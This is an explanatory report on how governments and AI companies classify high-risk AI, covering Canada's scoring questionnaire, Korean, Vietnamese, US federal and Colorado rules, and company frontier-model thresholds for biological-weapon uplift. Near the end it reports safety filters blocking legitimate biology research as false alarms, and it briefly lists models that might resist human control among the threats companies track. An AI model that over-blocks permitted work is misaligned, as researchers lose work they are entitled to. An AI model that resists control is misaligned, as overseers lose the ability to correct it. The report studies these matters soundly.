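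California considered a much stricter duty. As amended in March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) would have required operators to monitor AI in real time and to have a person approve every plan and action it proposed. Operators would also have had to assess their systems each year, and the state would have trained the people who oversaw them. The bill would have covered any AI that an operator deployed in critical infrastructure, with no separate test for safety components or high-risk uses.

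That rule is simple to apply but would be unworkable for fast systems. If dispatch software adjusts the output of power stations every four seconds, someone would have to approve 21,600 adjustments a day. The California Legislature exempted existing systems that a pause would destabilise, but not new ones. An agency could therefore have kept an old automated system running but might have been unable to replace it with a safer one.

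SB 833 also defined an operator as a state agency in charge of critical infrastructure, so a private power company could have run the same software without anyone's approval. The bill stalled in the state Assembly, but Senator Jerry McNerney's later bill on power and gas utilities would fill much of that gap.

The federal government gives infrastructure operators guidance on AI but does not sort their systems into risk tiers. An executive order of October 2023 directed the Department of Homeland Security to turn a voluntary framework for managing AI risks into guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The guidelines, published in April 2024, cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or operate AI. In November 2024 the department issued a second document, which suggests how cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others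 should divide responsibility for managing the risks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also worked with foreign governments on advice about operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. Its December 2025 principles advise operators to consider whether they need AI for a task, keep people responsible for safety, and plan for the AI to fail. These recommendations are closer to Microsoft's idea of a safety brake than anything in the EU's infrastructure entry is, but none of the guidance is binding.

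### Is critical infrastructure too broad a category?

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued in early 2024 that American lawmakers shouldn't base AI rules on the existing definition of critical infrastructure. Federal law defines it as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. In practice, the government divides it into 16 sectors, which include offices, shopping centres, casinos and makers of perfume. By the Mercatus Center's count, three of the sectors account for more than half of the American economy. That figure may be too high if the sectors overlap, but the category covers much more than power, water and transport.

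The government had a sensible reason to define the sectors broadly, because it wanted companies and agencies to share information about threats. Licensing a business such as a casino is a much greater burden than adding it to a mailing list. The Mercatus Center predicts that regulators would either regulate much of the economy or choose their own priorities, and that companies would delay using AI until they knew whether the rules applied to them. It makes this criticism even of a Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that was limited to AI with a significant effect on the direct operation of infrastructure.

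The Mercatus Center prefers a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure, an idea from a cybersecurity commission set up by Congress. The EU does something similar when it designates critical operators. But even the most important power company uses AI to answer customers' questions and check photographs of newly installed meters, so lawmakers would still have to decide which of each operator's AI systems need strict rules.

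## How do other governments define and assign the high-risk label?

The EU bases its high-risk tier mostly on lists of products and uses. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire. Like the EU, South Korea and Vietnam leave companies to make the first decision about whether a system is high-risk, but the state's role differs in each. In the United States, federal agencies label their own uses of AI. Colorado wrote a high-risk category into law in 2024 and removed it two years later, before it took effect.

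### Canada: a score from a questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must assess any software before using it to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, which produce a raw score of up to 169 points.

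| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting outsiders, checking its data and giving people a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80 percent of those points gets 15 percent off its raw score:

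Current score = raw score, if mitigation score < 0.8 × 77

Current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation score ≥ 0.8 × 77

The current score, taken as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100.

Suppose a department plans to use software that recommends which disability claims to approve, and the department's answers add up to a raw score of 95. That is 56 percent of the maximum, so the system belongs in Level III, "high impact". The department needs 61.6 mitigation points for the 15 percent score reduction. With 61 points the score stays at 95, but with 62 it falls to 0.85 × 95 = 80.75, which is 48 percent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The extra point could come from a better audit trail, which is unlikely to change the danger to claimants much.

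The discount affects the level only when the raw score is slightly above a cutoff. A system at 70 percent stays in Level III even with perfect mitigation. Departments also can't lower the level just by carrying out the measures it requires, because only a new assessment with updated information can change it. Without that rule, a system could leave Level III by meeting the Level III duties and then no longer have to meet them.

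Adding up points lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another, which a scheme that put severity first would not allow. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision, and zero everywhere else, would score 60 points, or 36 percent, and be placed in Level II, which the government defines as "moderate impact". A system with zero in those two areas and the maximum in the other four would score 109 points, or 64 percent, and be placed in Level III. Real systems won't score at these extremes, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on factors other than the effects on people.

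A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If the department in the example couldn't answer questions worth 12 of its 95 points, it would have 83 points, or 49 percent, and its system would be in Level II. The American medical device regulator does the opposite and starts unfamiliar devices in its highest class. Canada's rule does less harm if departments find the missing answers later, and they must complete the assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and before launch. But an answer still missing at launch, such as whether the system works equally well for disabled people, may concern the risk that matters.

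The level determines how much outside review and human involvement a system needs. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the policy behind the questionnaire, let software make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also required the head of the department to approve a Level III system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. A department therefore had good reasons to want a system to score no higher than 50 percent, the upper limit for Level II.

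Departments must publish their final results, including low ones. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that helps staff prioritise active claims gave it a raw score of 30 under an older version of the tool. That put the software in Level I, which required neither peer review nor public notice. The published results include the answers behind the score, so outsiders who think 30 is too low can read them.

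The scheme covers only part of the federal government and doesn't apply to private companies. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers the defence department but not the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It also leaves out systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them.

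### South Korea: a list, and a ministry that answers questions

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its strict category is "high-impact AI", which has two conditions:

High-impact = listed area AND potential for a significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights

South Korea's high-risk areas include energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The government can add others by decree. AI that sets the output of power stations fits the Korean definition more easily than the EU's infrastructure category, because the Korean definition doesn't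 require AI in the energy supply to be a safety component.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company to work out whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. A company that isn't sure can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm, submitting documents such as an overview of the service, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's guide, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The Act's draft implementing decree gave the ministry 30 days to reply, Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025. An earlier draft required the minister to consider the area of use, its particular characteristics, and the extent, severity and frequency of the risks to fundamental rights, according to the law firm Lee & Ko's summary for Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025).

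The ministry considers frequency, so a company with good test results might persuade it that a product in a listed area is harmless enough to stay out of the category. The EU doesn't give the developer of a CV-ranking tool that opportunity. The procedure should also help small companies that can't afford a long legal opinion. But asking is voluntary, so the ministry will probably hear most from careful companies with borderline products and least from companies that expect an unwelcome answer.

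The ministry's help desk received 552 enquiries in about ten weeks, and 19.6 percent of the questions were about whether something counted as high-impact, according to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*. Enquiries fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. The ministry took this as a sign that companies understood the law better, but the most worried companies may also have called first.

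The wording of the law causes some uncertainty. One area covers judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as" hiring and loan decisions. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that companies can't tell whether this includes setting insurance premiums, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring. Kang also described a possible gap, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The Act applies to companies that "provide" AI, or products and services that use it. A bank that screens loan applicants with software it built itself could argue that it only uses AI internally to provide loans, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the software.

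Kang didn't endorse that argument and wanted the government to rule it out. Shin & Kim's guide also weighs against it, because it treats a company that builds its own AI and offers loan screening as both a developer and a deployer of high-impact AI. But the transparency rules exempt AI that a company uses solely for its internal business. If banks could rely on that exemption, an applicant's protection would depend on whether the bank bought or wrote its software.

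Companies that offer high-impact AI must tell users about it in advance, manage its risks, be able to explain its results, have people supervise it, and keep records for five years. They only have to make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights. But public bodies must give preference to products that have had such an assessment, which gives companies that want to sell to the government a reason to do one.

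The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The government can fine a company directly for failing to notify users, but it can fine a company for poor risk management only if the company disobeys an order to fix it. A company that wrongly decides its product isn't high-impact therefore risks a fine for the missing notice and an order to meet the other requirements. For a large bank, the fine may be less than the cost of complying.

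Companies are unlikely to be fined yet, because the ministry suspended fines and most investigations for at least a year, with exceptions for cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The suspension ends in January 2027. Kim Si-so (2026) reported in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension on 8 December 2026. The federation argued that the government hadn't finalised its detailed standards for high-impact AI, so a company might build its systems to meet the provisional ones and have to rebuild them later. Only 2 percent of the 101 startups in a survey released in January said they had a plan and were preparing. The employers have a point about the unfinished standards, but another extension would give the ministry fewer cases to learn from about where its definition fails.

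### Vietnam: the developer notifies the state

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three tiers. High-risk systems could do significant harm to people's lives, health or legal rights, or to public interests or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

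The middle tier depends on deception, so a higher tier doesn't always mean greater potential harm. A customer service chatbot that sounds human could be medium-risk even if the worst it can do is give someone the wrong opening hours, while an invoice-sorting program whose mistakes cost a company more could be low-risk.

The developer classifies the system before anyone uses it, and prepares a file that supports the classification if the result is medium or high. It must then notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the result through an online portal. A developer that can't determine the tier can ask the ministry for guidance, as in South Korea. A deployer can normally rely on the developer's classification, but if it changes the system in a way that creates new or greater risks, the two must reclassify it.

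Suppose a Vietnamese company sells a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. If the company classifies it as high-risk, the ministry learns that the tool exists, who made it and what the company thinks its risks are. The ministry can compare it with similar products and ask why a rival put its own tool in a lower tier. The prime minister issues a list of high-risk systems that an outside body must also certify before use. Developers of other high-risk systems can check compliance themselves.

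If the company classifies the same tool as low-risk, it doesn't have to notify the ministry. The notification duty therefore works well for honest developers and for disputes between the upper tiers, but it misses the most serious under-classification. The EU partly addresses this by making developers register systems that have a listed use but qualify for an exception. Vietnam could require a short notice for low-risk systems in sensitive fields such as health care. This would add some paperwork but give the ministry a list to sample from.

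Vietnam also gave existing systems time to comply. Most have until 1 March 2027, but those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027, presumably because hospitals and banks can't replace their software quickly. As a result, some of the riskiest systems will be the last to get a tier.

### American federal agencies: a presumption and a waiver

The US federal government has no general AI law for companies, but it has rules for its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set them out in memo M-25-21 in April 2025. The memo replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety with a single category, "high-impact AI". A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety.

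The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions about government benefits, and safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and electricity grids. An agency can conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, but it has to document why. The North American grid's security chief recommended a similar starting point in 2009, but under the memo the agency itself decides whether its explanation is good enough.

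For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal. The memo gave them a year to put these practices in place, after which they were supposed to stop using any AI that didn't comply.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific use after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB but doesn't need its permission first. A disaster agency might reasonably skip months of testing for software that finds earthquake survivors in satellite images. A benefits agency with a long backlog could try to use the same ground, since almost any delay can be described as an obstacle to operations.

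The chief AI officer, who grants waivers, also has the job of promoting AI within the agency and so has a stake in getting projects finished. Boeing's in-house reviewers had a similar conflict, although a civil servant doesn't lose sales if a project is late. Waivers do have one advantage over a lower classification, because the agency still has to call the use high-impact, which leaves a record that it skipped a safeguard. If the agency instead finds that the AI isn't a principal basis for the decision, the safeguards never apply.

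### Colorado: a label adopted and then dropped

Colorado's 2024 Act was the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in one. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and education. A system was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome.

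This wording covers more than the federal memo's "principal basis". Suppose a landlord accepts any applicant who scores at least 60 out of 100. Staff award up to 90 points, and an AI system awards up to 10 for predicted reliability. The AI controls only a tenth of the available points, so it is hardly the principal basis for the decision. But it determines the outcome for anyone who gets between 50 and 59 points from the staff, so it would have been a substantial factor under the Colorado Act.

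Developers of high-risk systems would have had to tell deployers about the systems' limits and use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination caused by the systems. Deployers would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment, with some relief for small businesses. Deployers would also have had to notify people and let them appeal unfavourable decisions. Companies would have classified their own systems, and the state attorney general could have demanded their documents.

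When Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024, he said he worried that a complex set of duties in one state would discourage companies from developing AI there. He also objected that the Act regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Legislators delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the new date, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act.

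The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions and has no high-risk label. The landlord's tool would probably still be covered, since it decides the outcome for applicants near the pass mark. The duties change more than the coverage does. The law removes the impact assessments and mainly requires companies to tell people when they use such a tool, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

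The old Act was a problem for businesses because they had to do most of the work before they knew whether their tools would harm anybody. A firm with 60 employees that bought a common hiring product might have had to assess it every year, as would thousands of other customers, even though none of them could see how it worked. Supporters of the change can also argue that a company assessing its own tool has little reason to look hard for bias, and that an explanation helps a rejected applicant more than a report in the company's files.

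Consumer advocates object that the new law relies on individuals to find problems that they can't see. For example, a hiring tool might screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and pass 300 of the men and 200 of the women. Each of the 800 rejected women might get an accurate but incomplete explanation, such as too little recent experience, but none would learn that the tool passes men 1.5 times as often. A human reviewer might correct one woman's result, but the tool would still treat the next applicant the same way. Finding the disparity requires comparing the two groups, and the impact assessment was the part of the 2024 Act most likely to make a company do that.

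The advocates' objection seems stronger for discrimination, which often shows up only when many decisions are compared. The businesses have a better case on ordinary errors, because the person affected can often spot them. Colorado could have kept a much smaller duty, for instance by requiring developers to publish a single set of pass rates for each group that covers all their customers. No company ever had to complete one of the original assessments under the 2024 Act, so there is no evidence about how well they would have worked.

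### Who decides, and when

In each of these schemes, the organisation that builds or uses the AI makes the first decision on whether the stricter rules apply, and is supposed to make it before the system affects anyone. The schemes differ more in what happens when the organisation decides they don't.

| Scheme | Who decides first | When | Record of a decision that the stricter rules don't apply |
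|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The department using the system | At the design stage and again before launch | Published questionnaire and score |
| South Korea | The company offering the AI | Before offering it | None that the state routinely sees, unless the company asks for confirmation |
| Vietnam | The developer | Before use | No notification for low-risk systems |
| US federal agencies | The agency | Before use | Written explanation if the use is on the presumed list |
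| Colorado, from 2027 | The companies that build and use the tool | Before use | None that the state routinely sees |

The public bodies leave better records than companies do, partly because a government can order its own departments to publish information without disputes over trade secrets. The strongest checks therefore apply to public bodies, which have less to gain from a low classification than a company with a product to sell. In South Korea, Vietnam and Colorado, a company that wrongly concludes that the strict rules don't apply may be noticed only after a complaint, an accident or an investigation.

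## How do AI companies grade their own products and models?

Many of the companies that must classify their AI under these laws already sorted it under their own rules. Microsoft grades the uses of its products by what they could do to people, much as the EU does with its list of high-risk uses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also grade their most capable models by dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

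### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft has had an internal rulebook for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, since 2019. Under the 2022 version, a product team had to complete an impact assessment early in development, usually while still deciding what the product would do. The team described the intended uses, the people the system could affect and the ways it could harm them. It had to update the assessment at least once a year and whenever it added a use.

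Some products also need a "sensitive use" review. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists three triggers, any of which is enough. A product needs a review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to health care might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might
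- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public spaces might if they deterred people from assembling

The words "or misuse" make these triggers broader than the EU's listed-use route, which depends on the intended purpose. Even if Microsoft ruled out hiring in all its materials for a chatbot, its reviewers would still have to consider that use if they could foresee it. Microsoft can set such broad triggers because a review may end with some advice, whereas the EU's high-risk label brings a full set of legal duties.

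The product team notifies Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Specialists from that office then work with the engineers, sometimes alongside a red team that attacks the product to find weaknesses. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the programme. The reviewers are therefore separate from the product team but work for the same company, like the Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft for the FAA.

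A review can lead to extra testing, new safeguards, a limited release or a refusal. Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses, which its Office of Responsible AI updates periodically. Microsoft can't deploy another company's AI for a restricted use.

In May 2023, Microsoft reported roughly 600 completed reviews since 2019, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months. In its 2026 report, the company counted more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 38. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30 percent were products built for particular customers.

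Microsoft doesn't say alongside these figures how many projects the reviewers changed or stopped, which would better measure how strict they are. It has described a few cases. A California police department wanted to run real-time facial recognition on body and patrol car cameras. Microsoft declined the deal after a sensitive-use review found the idea premature, as its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, recounted in 2021. In 2023 the company again said it had declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

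The review of Copilot Health, a service that answers people's medical questions, seems to have affected the service's design. The reviewers and the product team worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about a sore calf. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and in May 2026 Microsoft released it to a limited group of American adults. But Microsoft says the team considered safety from the outset, so it might have added the questions without a review.

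Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, needed a review because of its "agentic capabilities". None of the three triggers mentions autonomy, so Microsoft appears to apply them more broadly than their wording suggests. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. EU law treats evaluating workers as a high-risk use, so the refusal may also help Microsoft argue that Cowork belongs in a lower legal tier.

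Microsoft, which reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products in the year to June 2026, has recently rebuilt the Standard and changed how it sorts such products. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns the relevant requirements. This resembles Canada's questionnaire, and it should produce more consistent results than asking each team to judge how risky its own product is. A wrong answer can still lead the software to assign the wrong requirements, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the process.

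### How companies grade models by dangerous abilities

A developer can't list in advance the uses of a model that thousands of other companies will build into their products, so reviewing uses is less effective there. The frameworks for advanced models instead assess what a model could help someone do. They use different terms but follow the same five steps: name a threat, set a capability threshold, test the model, decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and apply safeguards.

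The companies name similar threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also covers harmful manipulation of people and models that might resist human control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has five categories: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

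A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic considers whether the model can replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between helping novices with known threats ("High") and helping experts with new ones ("Critical").

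Developers usually begin with cheap automated tests and move on to expensive tests with human experts if the results are worrying. Microsoft looks for "leading indicators" of a dangerous ability before assessing it in more depth. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the danger threshold, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. This helps only if abilities grow gradually enough for a model to fall between the two thresholds.

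Someone then has to decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Under the first version of Microsoft's framework, the company's executive officers or their delegates decide, and Microsoft says its 2026 update did not change operational policy.

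| Company | Tiers for biological weapons | Who decides | What a higher tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | Stronger safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High (helps novices with known threats) and Critical (helps experts with novel ones, or works without people) | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
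| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | One critical level, for help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Internal governance bodies | An approved argument that the model is safe enough to release |
| Microsoft | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Reducing the risk to medium or low before release |

AI companies define their risk tiers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic base theirs on who could do what with the model's help, while Google DeepMind also considers how much harm would follow. Two companies could therefore test the same model, agree about its abilities and still put it in different tiers.

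Companies have sometimes placed a model in a higher tier because they couldn't rule out that it belonged there. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. This caution is easier for a company when the higher tier only means adding filters than when it means not releasing the product.

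In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI recounts. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February and describes as a voluntary framework, no longer contains that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

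Companies can reasonably argue that pausing alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals. But if each company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all of them. Crossing a threshold then has no fixed consequence, so the threshold gives the public less assurance than its wording suggests.

### The November 2026 biology decision

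Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore sorts customers as well as models, and a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user can get different answers from the same underlying model.

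Anthropic had to decide whether this model had reached CB-2. It had faced the same question in September with Claude Opus 5.5, a smaller step in the same series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, says the company treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Those weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

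Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 partly through an exercise in which people used the model to work on difficult scientific problems and submitted reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements, presumably as safe substitutes for work on weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results.

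- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report so far had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and overestimating how new an idea was.

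Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at recognising which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

The time savings alone could support the opposite conclusion. At eight hours a day, 15 working days come to 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that the participants were asked about. If CB-2 covers any model that meaningfully speeds up experts, this one seems to qualify. The low feasibility scores are the best counterargument, because producing an unworkable plan quickly doesn't bring anyone much closer to a weapon. But an expert team could supply some of the judgement that the model lacks, and a team of bacteriophage experts submitted the report with the highest overall score.

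The figures on time are also less reliable than they look, because graders and participants estimated them and no comparison group worked without the model. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The participants in Anthropic's exercise could likewise have overestimated how much the model helped them.

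Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but objected to the method, which he described as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", although he thought this usually led to good decisions. He wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have triggered the threshold. If a company doesn't specify this in advance, it can judge almost any set of results to be below the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model stayed in its tier because of its abilities or because of the new wording.

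A numerical threshold wouldn't settle every dispute either. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's September system card refers to a sustained doubling in the pace of development and says the company's internal measures did not show one. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but its uncertainty is far larger than the gap.

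Anthropic also cited outside testing of Opus 5.5 by METR (2026) as consistent with its conclusion about AI research. The tests provided evidence about the model's abilities, but METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers could easily mistake such a test for an endorsement of the tier.

### Could the tests miss a sudden jump?

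Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a step change in advance. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, the company decides the difference is small, and the model stays below the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that have kept the models below it. The company might recognise the change only after releasing the model that made it possible.

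The exercise gives some support to this worry. The teams had significant operational problems. Anthropic thought these came from particular products and tools and did not necessarily reflect the model's abilities. Anthropic or a customer could fix such problems without training a new model, and Mythos 5.2 might then do better than it did in the test. A tier assigned to the model at release, like Boeing's grade for MCAS, wouldn't reflect the change.

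Frequent releases reduce the danger somewhat. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 three weeks later and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that, so there was little time for each model to improve on the last. But small steps make it easy to compare each model only with its predecessor and never with the original starting point. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80 percent between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz called the overall results a modest improvement. Three more increases of that size would bring the estimate to about 85 working days.

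In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encouraged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. To their knowledge, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated CB-2 test in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. An old test is useful for comparing models, but it reveals little once most models do well on it.

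Safeguards can limit the damage from a wrong grade. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology protections as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though it had placed the model below CB-2. If the company had underestimated the model, those protections would still have applied to ordinary users. Customers with access to Mythos have fewer restrictions, so Anthropic depends more on having chosen those customers well.

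Strong filters can block legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because too many of them were false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons, so a vaccine researcher without special access may still have requests blocked because of the model's tier.

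### Do the tests measure the risk?

A capability test measures at most one part of the risk. Suppose N people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a probability p₀ of succeeding without AI and p₁ with it. If a successful attack does harm s on average, the extra harm to expect from the model is

Extra expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × s

The tests address the difference between p₁ and p₀, the chances that a person succeeds with and without AI. They don't measure how many people would try. If 100 people tried each year, and AI raised each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the world would go from an average of one success a century to one a decade. Companies can't observe such small probabilities directly, so they test easier tasks and infer the probabilities from the results.

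People with scientific training may also misuse a model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A company would need to test with both experts and novices to measure how much a model helps trained users and how many more people could attempt the work.

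Most tests also leave out laboratory work. A model can answer questions about a procedure better than many biologists, but a beginner using it may still contaminate the samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

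AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the core set of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others.

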